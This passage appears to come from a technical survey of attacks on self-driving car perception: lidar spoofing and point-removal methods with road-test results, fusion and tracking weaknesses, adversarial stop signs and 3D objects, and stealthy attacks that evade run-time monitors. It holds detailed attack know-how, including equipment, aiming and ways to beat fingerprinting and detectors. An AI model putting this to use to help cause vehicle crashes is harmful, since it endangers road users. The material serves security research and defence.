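The first removal attack, also by Shin and colleagues, shone a strong continuous beam into the lidar and hid a 41 × 42 cm metal plate for less than four seconds. A synchronised attack from 2023 was far more effective and removed about 4,000 points from a VLP-16. It made an object's points appear so close to the lidar that they were discarded, as most lidars treat very short readings as unreliable. This attack also depends on predicting each pulse, so timing randomisation and fingerprinting stop it.

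Sato and colleagues found a removal attack, which they call high-frequency removal, that doesn't require predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker fires pulses at a higher rate than the lidar does, so that a false pulse can interfere with each measurement whenever it happens. Randomising the lidar's timing therefore doesn't help.

Suppose false pulses arrive once every microsecond. The lidar's own pulse may leave at any moment in that interval, so the next false pulse arrives between 0 and 1,000 nanoseconds later, and the point moves to a random distance between 0 and 150 m. The chance that it lands within 2 m of its true position is about 4/150, or 2.7%. A car that normally returns 2,000 points would keep about 53 of them near the right place, scattered among false ones.

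In a physical test, this attack hid five cars at once from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. It also worked on most of the newer lidars, removing about 4,100 points on the Helios and 19,200 on the Livox Horizon. The XT32, which uses fingerprinting, lost only 113 points, or 2.1% of those in the attacked sector. The attack also had almost no effect on the Ouster OS1-32, but only because that lidar uses an unusual wavelength and the team had no suitable laser. An attacker with one might do much better, so the result is weak evidence that the OS1-32 is secure.

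According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the attacked point cloud is so close to random noise that nobody can recover the original scene from it. The paper proposes using the full waveform instead, which is the receiver's complete signal over time before it is converted to points. The real echo may still be present there beside the false pulses.

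### Tests on moving vehicles

Before 2025, researchers had tested lidar spoofing on moving targets at no more than 5 km/h and from no more than 15 m away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) extended the tests to 60 km/h and 110 m. The laser works only while it hits the lidar's small window, and at 100 m an aiming error of 1° misses by 1.7 m. The team aimed with an infrared camera, which finds the lidar by the light the lidar emits. In an indoor test, the infrared camera found the lidar at least 90% of the time at up to 20 m, while an ordinary camera with an object detector failed at 10 m. A motor at the roadside kept the laser pointed at the lidar. The device cost about $2,300, plus about $11,000 for general-purpose laboratory equipment.

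In the main road test, a car carrying a Livox Horizon drove towards a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of its lane. High-frequency removal hid the pedestrian as follows at 60 km/h:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed under attack | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% |

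The paper gives a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The braking car, which slows at 6 m/s², would need 23 m. If it first detected the pedestrian 20 m away and braked at once, it would still be travelling at about 6 m/s when it reached the pedestrian.

These percentages are based on scans from only four runs at each speed. At ten scans a second, four runs contain about 24 scans between 30 and 20 m, so 96% would mean the detector found the pedestrian in only one scan. The software that tracks objects over time determines whether one detection is enough to make a car brake.

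Sato and colleagues also developed an adaptive version of the attack to defeat fingerprinting. If false pulses arrive fast enough, two of them will almost always have the right gap, but firing that fast overheats the laser and makes it too weak. The adaptive attack fires at the higher rate only while the lidar is scanning the target, so the laser can cool between scans. Against two stationary lidars with fingerprinting, it removed at least 96% of the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high.

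The road results against fingerprinting are less convincing. At 60 km/h, the adaptive attack hid the pedestrian from a Hesai AT128 every time beyond 40 m and 87% of the time at 30 to 40 m. At 20 to 30 m it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time there even without an attack. The attack therefore had no visible effect at the distance where the car would have to brake. Sato and colleagues attribute this to their device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's light, which it needs for timing. They expect better equipment to solve the problem, which seems plausible given how quickly earlier equipment limits disappeared, but they have not shown that it does.

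Sato and colleagues were the first to spoof the lidar of a vehicle controlled by driving software. Their small vehicle ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and used a VLP-32c lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under a high-frequency removal attack, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of an injected wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

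The fast tests therefore measured detection without any software acting on the result. The test that ended in a collision took place at walking pace, with a lidar that has neither of the newer protections. Sato and colleagues argue from these two results that a high-speed collision is very likely feasible. That conclusion is reasonable for a vehicle that relies on one unprotected lidar, but a robotaxi also has cameras and radar. The 2025 survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* traces a path from lidar removal attacks to a collision only where lidar dominates the combined estimate.

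### Limits that remain, and newer targets

The moving tests also show that close objects are hard to fake. At 60 km/h, an injected wall 20 to 30 m ahead of the car had about 1,000 points and covered 10.4°, or about 4.5 m of width at 25 m. Within the last 10 m it covered only 4.7°, or about 40 cm at 5 m, where a real car would fill about 20°. However, driving software may well have started braking before the wall becomes that narrow. A false obstacle needs to appear in only a few scans to cause hard braking, whereas an attack that hides a real object has to last.

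The road tests used a straight, flat road, with the spoofer at the known height of the lidar. One device can follow only one lidar, though several devices could attack several lidars. High-frequency removal leaves a conspicuous patch of noise, which should be easier for a monitor to detect than a realistic fake car.

Other attacks target the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots find their position by matching the current point cloud to a map or to earlier scans, so false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) selects the places where the matching is most vulnerable and reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Its successor, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), injects changing shapes, which makes it less dependent on the surroundings. But the attacker needs to know the lidar's scan pattern, so the attack may have little effect on lidars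 with random timing or pulse fingerprinting. Many closed-loop proofs bound the position error, and these attacks can raise that error to metres while every real object stays visible.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference, rather than light, to disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors or beam-steering parts. A fingerprint in the laser light might not help against interference that enters after the receiver.

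Lidar designers have begun to treat spoofing as a security problem. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip with a threat model stated in advance. The attacker may send pulses of any timing and strength and may know how the defence works, but can't predict the random values the lidar uses for each shot. A safety proof could assume this kind of unpredictability, because it comes from a random choice inside the sensor and doesn't depend on how good the attacker's laser is.

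Some existing proofs instead assume a limit on the width of the sector an attacker can spoof. One proof based on barrier certificates assumes 8°, the width Cao and colleagues achieved in 2019. Limits on the number of spoofed points have the same weakness. The figures below come from different lidars and conditions, and the drop in 2025 reflects the change from a stationary target to one moving at 60 km/h.

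| Year | Attack and target | Horizontal angle | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Petit and colleagues, relay | attacker's direction only | at least 200 |
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues, injection, VLP-16 | a single short line | 10 |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues, injection, VLP-16 | 8° | about 100, of which 60 stable |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues, injection, VLP-16 | 10° | 200 |
| 2023 | Synchronised removal, VLP-16 | – | about 4,000 |
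| 2023 | Sato and colleagues, injection, VLP-16 | over 80° | over 6,000 |
| 2023 | Sato and colleagues, high-frequency removal, Livox Horizon | 82° | about 19,200 |
| 2025 | Sato and colleagues, injection at 60 km/h, VLP-32c | 3° to 10° | 248 to 1,016 |
| 2025 | Sato and colleagues, adaptive removal, stationary AT128 with fingerprinting | 60° | 90% of those in the sector |

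## From a false measurement to a collision: sensor fusion, tracking and planning

If a perception error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer guarantees safety, but the car crashes only if the error also gets through the rest of the driving software. Sensor fusion combines several sensors' measurements into one estimate. Tracking links detections from successive frames into a single object with a position and a speed. Prediction extrapolates that object's motion, planning chooses the car's own path and speed, and control carries out the plan with the steering and brakes. Any of these stages can remove the error, and some can also amplify it.

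Researchers have seldom checked which of the two happens. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and only four of those had been tested against a system with sensor fusion.

### The error propagation graph

Zhang and colleagues drew a *system error propagation graph* for each attack they reviewed. A node in the graph is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Arrows lead from one node to the next, and each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. Three attributes of the error decide most of these conditions:

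| Attribute | Weak attack | Medium | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | error is uncontrolled | intended error, but quite uncertain | reliable control over the error |
| Continuity | one frame | several frames, with gaps | every frame |
| Distance from the car | too far away to matter | will matter soon | requires an immediate response |

A detection error disturbs tracking only if it lasts for several frames, and prediction only if it is present in nearly every frame. It causes hard braking or a collision only if the false or missing object is close. But tracking can also help the attacker by bridging gaps between detections, which can raise the error's continuity from medium to high. Prediction can help by extending an object's motion into the future, which can turn an error at medium distance into a close one.

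The graphs record expert judgement, not measurements. Two researchers drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements, and 15 specialists each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% of the specialists rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often.

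### Fusion

In *late fusion*, a separate network detects objects in each sensor's data, and fixed rules then match the results. If an attacker hides a real car from the lidar but the camera still detects it, rules that keep every object reported by either sensor will keep the car. But those rules also accept a false object that only one sensor reports. Rules that require both sensors to agree would reject the false object but also miss the real car. With two sensors, designers must choose which kind of attack to make harder. With more sensors, they can use voting, and some voting schemes have a proof.

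An attacker can also target the matching step. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception, only a few of which concerned fusion. One of these is the *frustum attack* by Hallyburton and colleagues, which falsifies only the lidar data. A common matching rule projects the lidar's box into the camera image and accepts the match if the projected box overlaps the camera's box enough. The points in space that fall inside one box in the image form a pyramid extending away from the camera, called a frustum. If the attacker keeps the false lidar points inside a real car's frustum, the two boxes still match, even though the distance is wrong.

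For the braking car, suppose the lidar measures an obstacle at 35.3 m when it is actually at 27.3 m. At the greater distance, the projected lidar box is 77% as tall and wide as the camera's box, so it covers about 60% of its area. A rule that requires 50% overlap accepts the match. The match confirms that there is an obstacle but does not correct the 8 m error.

Fusion of continuous quantities, such as the car's own position, usually weights each source by how reliable it currently appears. With a lidar-based position z_L and a satellite position z_G, whose errors have standard deviations σ_L and σ_G, the standard formula is

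z = (σ_G² z_L + σ_L² z_G) / (σ_L² + σ_G²).

If σ_G is 1 m and σ_L is 0.1 m, the satellite position has a weight of about 1%, so a false shift of 10 m moves the estimate by 10 cm. On a road with few landmarks, σ_L might rise to 1 m, and the same shift would move the estimate by 5 m. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues that takes the vehicle off the road despite fusion by falsifying satellite signals at moments when they can override the better sensors.

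A false position also affects other modules. Some cars use their position to decide where in the camera image to look for a traffic light, and Xu and colleagues point out that a shifted position can make such a car obey the wrong light.

Fusion also requires measurements from the same moment. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data in a recorded scene by one second, and the fusion network BEVFusion then missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, lidar data one second old overstate the distance to a stationary obstacle by 20 m, ten times the braking car's error bound, even if every point was accurate when recorded. Some published attacks have delayed perception by more than eight seconds.

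### Tracking and prediction

A tracker typically starts a track when the detector has reported an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a detection. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, so a false object that lasts three frames has no effect, and neither does failing to detect a real object for five frames. But once a false object has a track, one detection in every six frames is enough to maintain the track.

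An attacker can break a track without causing any position error. In a recorded scene, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker matched objects by type, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the car's track after half a second. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system had no prediction for a vehicle that the detector had located correctly throughout.

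The survey's main worked example is a lidar attack that makes a car brake hard. The most direct method would be to create a false car just ahead, but faking objects within about 5 m is difficult with current spoofing equipment. The attacker can instead create a false car at medium range and make it move. The tracker then assigns the false car a speed, the prediction module extends its path until it conflicts with the real car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

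Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the false car is 25 m ahead in the next lane, 3.6 m to the side. The false car moves forward at 5 m/s and towards the car's lane at 2 m/s. The gap closes at 15 m/s and reaches zero after 1.7 seconds, when the false car will have moved 3.3 m sideways and be almost directly in front. To avoid it, the car has to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more, although no false point has come closer than 25 m.

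However, the false motion has to be steady. In Sato and colleagues' lidar tests, the injected pattern jumped by about 35 cm between scans. At ten scans a second, a sideways jump that large looks like a speed of 3.5 m/s, which would mask the intended 2 m/s. The attack would have to last long enough for the tracker to average over many scans and pick up the intended motion.

Zhang and colleagues inferred this route from separate results and did not test it. It also assumes that the lidar dominates the fused estimate. Safeguards in real driving software may also block it. Apollo smooths tracks before prediction, may skip prediction for slow objects, and uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. On a marked road, it might predict that the false car will stay in its lane. According to Zhang and colleagues, a published attack that made a parked car appear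 about to move would fail because Apollo makes no prediction for a stationary object.

### Errors that matter to the planner

Many perception errors would not change what a car has to do, and Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that these should not count as sensing failures. He uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving distances, to decide which errors count. For example, a car that misses an object 50 m off the side of the road still meets every RSS requirement. Weast also considers detections of objects that aren't there mainly a comfort problem, because unnecessary braking causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance.

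This is a sensible way to count accidental failures, and perception contracts make the same allowance. But attackers can choose failures that cause harm. Zhang and colleagues found that indirect errors, such as a missed traffic sign or a late detection, cause harm only in carefully designed scenes. A car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law without causing a collision, but an attacker can choose a busier junction.

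### Stop signs in a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often a car drove past a stop sign. They printed signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, put them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They then ran four detectors on the films and recorded the detection rate in nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per range.

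They applied these rates to a simulated car. The software randomly dropped the simulator's reports of the sign at the same rate as the detector had missed the real sign at that distance. The remaining reports went through a tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed controller. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

On average, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign in about 45% of frames, and the best one reached 71.2%. None of them made the car run the stop sign at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. The tracker had always registered the sign before the last point at which the car could stop, which at 30 mph is about 15 m from the line. Between 20 and 15 m, one of the attacked detectors still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames. If frames are independent, its chance of missing six particular frames in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than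 one in a million.

Ten runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 26% at that speed. The random dropping also treats frames as independent, but a fixed pattern probably causes misses in streaks, and trackers delete a track after a long streak of misses. The simulation may therefore understate how well the original attacks work.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. By the formula for apparent size, the number of frames in which a sign is about h pixels tall is proportional to 1/h² at constant speed, so a sign is about 50 pixels tall in four times as many frames as it is about 100 pixels tall. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally, but Wang and colleagues used this realistic distribution. They also concentrated on distances between the farthest point at which the detector could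 recognise the sign and the last point at which the vehicle could brake in time.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Runs past the sign, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

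Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The 10% result needed a further adjustment to the pattern. The share of missed frames predicted violations poorly. The original RP2 attack caused misses in 71.2% of frames but no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 caused misses in only 62.3% and made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph.

The filtering also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A car that brakes more gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the detector is easier to fool, so an attack that fails on a dry road may succeed on a slippery one.

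Pedestrians had less protection than stop signs. An earlier attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, caused collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs with its original design and in 82% after a redesign. In that test, Wang and colleagues added the patterns to recorded video digitally instead of printing them.

Commercial cars may filter out more attacks on signs than this simulated system, because many of them remember a sign until they have passed it, as Wang and colleagues found in later road tests. But a proof cannot rely on either the simulation or the road tests. To use the tracker in a proof, designers would have to include it in the model and add an assumption, for example that the detector always recognises the sign in four consecutive frames before the braking point and never misses six in a row after that. The original attacks usually did not break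 such an assumption, but the redesigned ones were optimised to do so. The zero violations reflected how attackers had designed their patterns until 2023, and the same paper then redesigned those patterns.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Safety arguments for cars with several sensors often assume that the sensors fail independently. Under that assumption, if a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in 10,000 cases, both miss it only once in 100 million. Engineers find this attractive because they can test for a rate of one in 10,000 but hardly for one in 100 million.

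*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper in which Mobileye introduced RSS, sets a target of at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake or other malfunction per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper instead proposes using separate sensing subsystems and treating a situation as safe if at least two of them report no danger.

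The paper doesn't require perfect independence. It calls two failures *one side c-approximate independent* if

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(first fails) · P(second fails).

If three subsystems each fail with probability at most p, the majority can be wrong only when at least one of the three pairs fails together. The probability of this is at most 3cp². For p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 3c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets a target of 10⁻⁹ if c is at most about 3.3. The paper concludes that about 100,000 examples per subsystem are enough, instead of a billion for the whole system.

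Weast applies the same reasoning to two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. He assumes each averages 10,000 hours between dangerous failures and multiplies the figures to get 100 million hours between joint failures. The units work only if failures within the same hour count as simultaneous. By his estimate, 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure in a few months. He insists that the subsystems be independent and criticises designs that feed all the sensors into one channel, but the failures he has in mind are mud on a lens or a radar confused by metal plates.

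*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines this saving in test data and finds that it depends on independence. For two subsystems that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ, the exact probability of a joint failure is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint rate from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million.

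An attack can raise c as much without showing up in the tests. In Mobileye's scheme, suppose that each subsystem fails by accident once in 100,000 cases, and that an attack defeats two of them together once in a million cases. Each attacked subsystem's failure rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 in 100,000, and a test of 100,000 examples would probably include no attacked case. But the joint failure rate is one in a million, 1,000 times the target, and c rises to about 8,300.

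Designers can't easily measure c either. To show from data alone that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion, they would need billions of joint examples, and the argument was meant to avoid that much testing. Instead, they have to argue that the sensors work on different physical principles and so fail for different reasons. That reasoning is fairly convincing for glare, which affects cameras more than radar, but an attacker can look for something that affects both.

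### One object that both sensors miss

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identifies an object's shape as a common factor that affects both sensors. Shape determines where the laser pulses reflect and how the surface looks in an image. A sticker, by contrast, changes what the camera records but barely affects a lidar.

The attack started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and computed the camera image and point cloud it would produce. It then moved points on the object's surface to lower the combined confidence of the camera and lidar networks, and repeated this for different distances and angles. The final cone looked slightly worn, with its surface points moved by about 3 cm on average. The 105 people in a user study generally found it as innocent-looking as the original.

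Cao and colleagues attacked the detection networks of Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both use late fusion. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the networks' outputs could have recovered it. They inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes in which the system had always detected the unaltered versions. The attack succeeded in every scene with the altered cone and with an altered bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with an altered toy car, depending on the networks.

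The joint failure rate in these scenes was therefore the attack's success rate. Even if the two networks had failed independently in each attacked scene, multiplying their failure rates would barely have lowered the joint rate, because two independent sensors that each miss an object 95% of the time both miss it about 90% of the time. Random dents of similar average size hid the cone from both networks in 8% of scenes. This suggests that damaged objects can cause joint failures without an attacker, although such failures were far more common when the shape was optimised.

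Cao and colleagues also tested the cone in a closed loop, with Apollo driving a simulated car at 30 km/h. In 100 runs with each cone, the car always hit the altered one and always stopped for the normal one. According to the logs, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker received no detections of it.

The physical evidence is weaker. A lidar on a real car missed a 75 cm altered cube in 107 of 108 frames, but that test had no camera. Cao and colleagues tested a camera and lidar together on a miniature road, with a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected the normal one at 19. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 5.8 m to stop, so the miniature test doesn't show that the cone stays hidden at the distances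 where the car has to react.

The attack also relied on full knowledge of the networks, although objects made for one pair of networks worked against other pairs about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not test systems in which a neural network performs the fusion. Of the defences they tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best, but it only reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, and an attacker who knew about it could probably adapt the attack to it.

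A separate emergency-braking system with radar might still stop the car. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems failed to prevent 60% of crashes. They also suggest fusing radar with lidar and camera, but warn that an object's shape affects radar too. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with all three sensors at once.

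## Detecting attacks at run time, and attacks no detector can find

A run-time monitor, the natural defense against all these attacks, is meant to detect when the car's perception error exceeds the bound. The car could then make a safe stop, and the proof would only have to cover the time before the alarm. But the car can't compute its perception error without knowing the true value. If it had a trustworthy measurement of the distance to the obstacle, it would use that to brake and wouldn't need the network's estimate. A monitor therefore has to look for side effects of a large error, and an attacker can try to cause the error without producing them.

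### What a monitor can check

Many monitors use the laws of motion, an approach that *Securing Platooning Vehicles* calls physics-based attack detection. The monitor predicts the next measurement from earlier measurements and commands, then subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get the *residual*. A *χ² detector* squares the residual, divides by its normal variance and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. A *CUSUM detector* keeps a running total of how far the residuals exceed their usual size, so it also reacts to small deviations that persist.

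The braking car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. With ten readings a second, the reported distance should fall by 2 m each time. If an 8 m error appears all at once, the reported distance rises by 6 m, and any of these detectors would raise an alarm. If the error instead grows by 10 cm per reading, it reaches 8 m after eight seconds, but the reported distance falls by 1.9 m each time, just as it would if the obstacle were a vehicle rolling away at 1 m/s.

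A constant 8 m error present from the first report does not change the residuals, because the readings still fall at the correct rate.

*Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* introduces a slow attack that SAVIOR, a detector based on a motion model, does not detect. The paper proposes adding a lidar and a software module that checks whether both sensors are measuring the same physical surroundings. This check helps only if the attacker can't falsify both sensors consistently. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about PhyScout, a detector that compares sensors with one another. PhyScout works against false satellite signals as long as the lidar and radar data are genuine, but not against an attacker who manipulates those sensors too.

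Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, and deceived a fusion network in 85.5% of 400 recorded scenes. He edited the recordings to imitate an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer, so the figure doesn't show how hard it is to produce such consistent false data on a road. The consistency check is useful mainly because such data are hard to produce. According to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an attacker who knows how the measurements depend on one another can often get past the check, but often has to compromise several sensors at once.

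Other detectors look for inconsistencies within the camera data. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that runs two networks on the same image. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines, so a patch that misleads only one of them produces a detectable mismatch between their outputs. The detector in *AD²* (2026) takes two successive sets of images from three cameras, so it can use differences between views and changes over time.

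### Detection rates against attackers who know the detector

A detector's results mean little unless the attackers in the test knew about it and tried to evade it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label fits its movement. If the network labels a car as a person, the box around it still moves and changes shape like a car's. To make evasion harder, PercepGuard also considers context such as the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera. Against attackers who knew how it worked, it detected 99% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In real-world tests with patches shown on a screen or projected, it detected 96% on average.

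Those are good results for a research detector, but a 5% false-alarm rate is too high to trigger emergency stops. Suppose one tracked object in 1,000 is under attack. Among 100,000 objects, the detector raises 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. The designers could wait for several alarms in a row, but waiting delays braking. If the car first reports an obstacle at 100 m when it is really 92 m away, it must start braking within 2.9 seconds to stop in time. Stopping can also be dangerous, and an attacker could deliberately set off the alarm to make the car stop on a motorway.

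PercepGuard's 99% also applies only to attacks that change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the boxes around objects so that the car mispredicts the objects' movements. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, while flagging 5% of scenes at random would have caught about 20.

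Detectors for cars that share their perception data have a similar problem. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker alters the shared data so that other cars detect an object in the wrong place. Two existing detectors, ROBOSAC and MATE, caught at most 5% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than guessing. The false position remained plausible, and so did MATE's trust score for each participant, which stayed stable. Xie and colleagues likewise designed the pattern on the umbrella they use to lure drones so that the false boxes change smoothly from frame to frame, which they say evades the latest detectors of this kind.

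Each of these attacks got past particular detectors, but a better one might catch it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that researchers usually define a stealthy attack relative to one type of detector, so another type may still find it. A much stronger claim is that some attacks get past every possible detector.

### A definition that covers every detector

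In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) prove such a claim for a class of machines that steer partly by camera. They define a detector as any rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm, based on all the network estimates and other sensor measurements the monitor has received so far. Let p_FA be the probability of an alarm in normal operation and p_TD the probability of an alarm under attack. The two are equal for a detector that guesses without using the data.

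An attack is *ε-stealthy* if no detector, at any time, achieves

p_TD > p_FA + ε.

With ε = 0.01, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% catches at most 6% of attacks. If ε is zero, the attack is *strictly stealthy*, and no detector does better than random guessing.

To prove this for every detector, including those nobody has invented yet, Khazraei and colleagues compare the data themselves. Let P be the probability distribution of the monitor's whole record in normal operation, and Q its distribution under attack, with densities p and q. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how easy it is to tell them apart:

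KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(q/p) over records drawn from Q.

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Khazraei and colleagues' first theorem states that an attack is ε-stealthy if, at every time,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is about 0.01, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 0.0001.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the detector with the largest possible p_TD − p_FA compares how likely the record is under attack with how likely it is in normal operation. That largest difference equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)) by a standard inequality. Substituting the theorem's limit on KL gives a bound of exactly ε.

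Total variation here compares the distributions of the *measurements*, the only data the monitor has, whereas the earlier inequality for coverage under attack used it to compare the distributions of the perception *error*. An attack can therefore leave the measurements almost unchanged while producing errors far outside those in the calibration runs and invalidating the coverage guarantee.

Running the monitor for longer doesn't make detection more likely, because the condition applies to the entire record since the attack began. An older definition allowed the divergence to grow in proportion to time, so a detector that ran long enough might still have caught the attack.

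### The fake state

An attack can meet this condition and still do damage if the false sensor readings it gives the controller are consistent with one another. The attacker chooses a shift s and makes every sensor report what it would report if the machine's state were x − s instead of its true state x. Khazraei and colleagues call x − s the *fake state*. In a car, the camera image has to look as if the car were slightly to one side, and the heading sensor's reading has to match. The shift starts very small and grows as a small deviation would if nobody controlled the machine.

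A machine with a single number as its state is enough to show why this works. The desired state is zero, and the equations are

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −0.7y(t).

Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% at each step. The controller halves the deviation at each step when the sensor reading is correct, because y(t) = x(t) gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t).

Now the attacker replaces the measurement with y(t) = x(t) − s(t), where s(0) = 0.01 and s(t+1) = 1.2s(t). Write e(t) for the fake state x(t) − s(t). Then

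e(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7e(t) − 1.2s(t) = 0.5e(t).

The fake state halves at every step, exactly as the true state does in normal operation. The controller successfully brings the fake state to zero. But the true state is the fake state plus the shift, so it moves away from zero along with the shift:

| Step | Shift | Reported state | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.012 | −0.005 | 0.007 |
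| 5 | 0.025 | −0.0003 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.062 | about 0 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.383 | about 0 | 0.383 |
| 26 | 1.145 | about 0 | 1.145 |

The perception error here is −s(t). If a safety proof for this machine allowed errors of up to 0.2, the attack would exceed that bound at step 17, when the reported state is indistinguishable from a healthy machine's.

In a machine without noise, a monitor could detect that the first report was −0.010 instead of zero. Real machines are noisy. If a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 acts on the state at every step, the fake state follows the same random law as the true state normally does, except for the initial jump of 0.01. The KL divergence is therefore at most ½ × (0.01/0.1)² = 0.005, however long the attack lasts, and by the theorem ε is about 0.07. If the attacker starts with a shift of 0.001 instead, ε falls to about 0.007, and the shift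 passes 1 after 38 steps rather than 26.

A secret test movement wouldn't expose the attack either. If the monitor briefly added a random command to u, the true and fake states would change by the same amount, because the fake state is the true state minus the shift.

This machine is one example of a general result in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022). If a machine has linear equations and a linear controller, and its state diverges without control, an attacker who starts with a small enough shift can push it arbitrarily far from its intended state while keeping ε as close to zero as desired.

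### Why good control helps the attacker

The controller's speed made no difference to stealth in the calculation above, because the fake state followed the normal law exactly. Khazraei and colleagues confirm that for linear machines with linear controllers, the attack doesn't depend on how the designers tuned the controller. With nonlinear machines it does. If f describes the machine's motion without control, the correct shift at the next step is

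s(t+1) = f(x̂(t)) − f(x̂(t) − s(t)),

where x̂ is the attacker's own estimate of the true state. Any error in that estimate moves the fake state slightly off its normal course.

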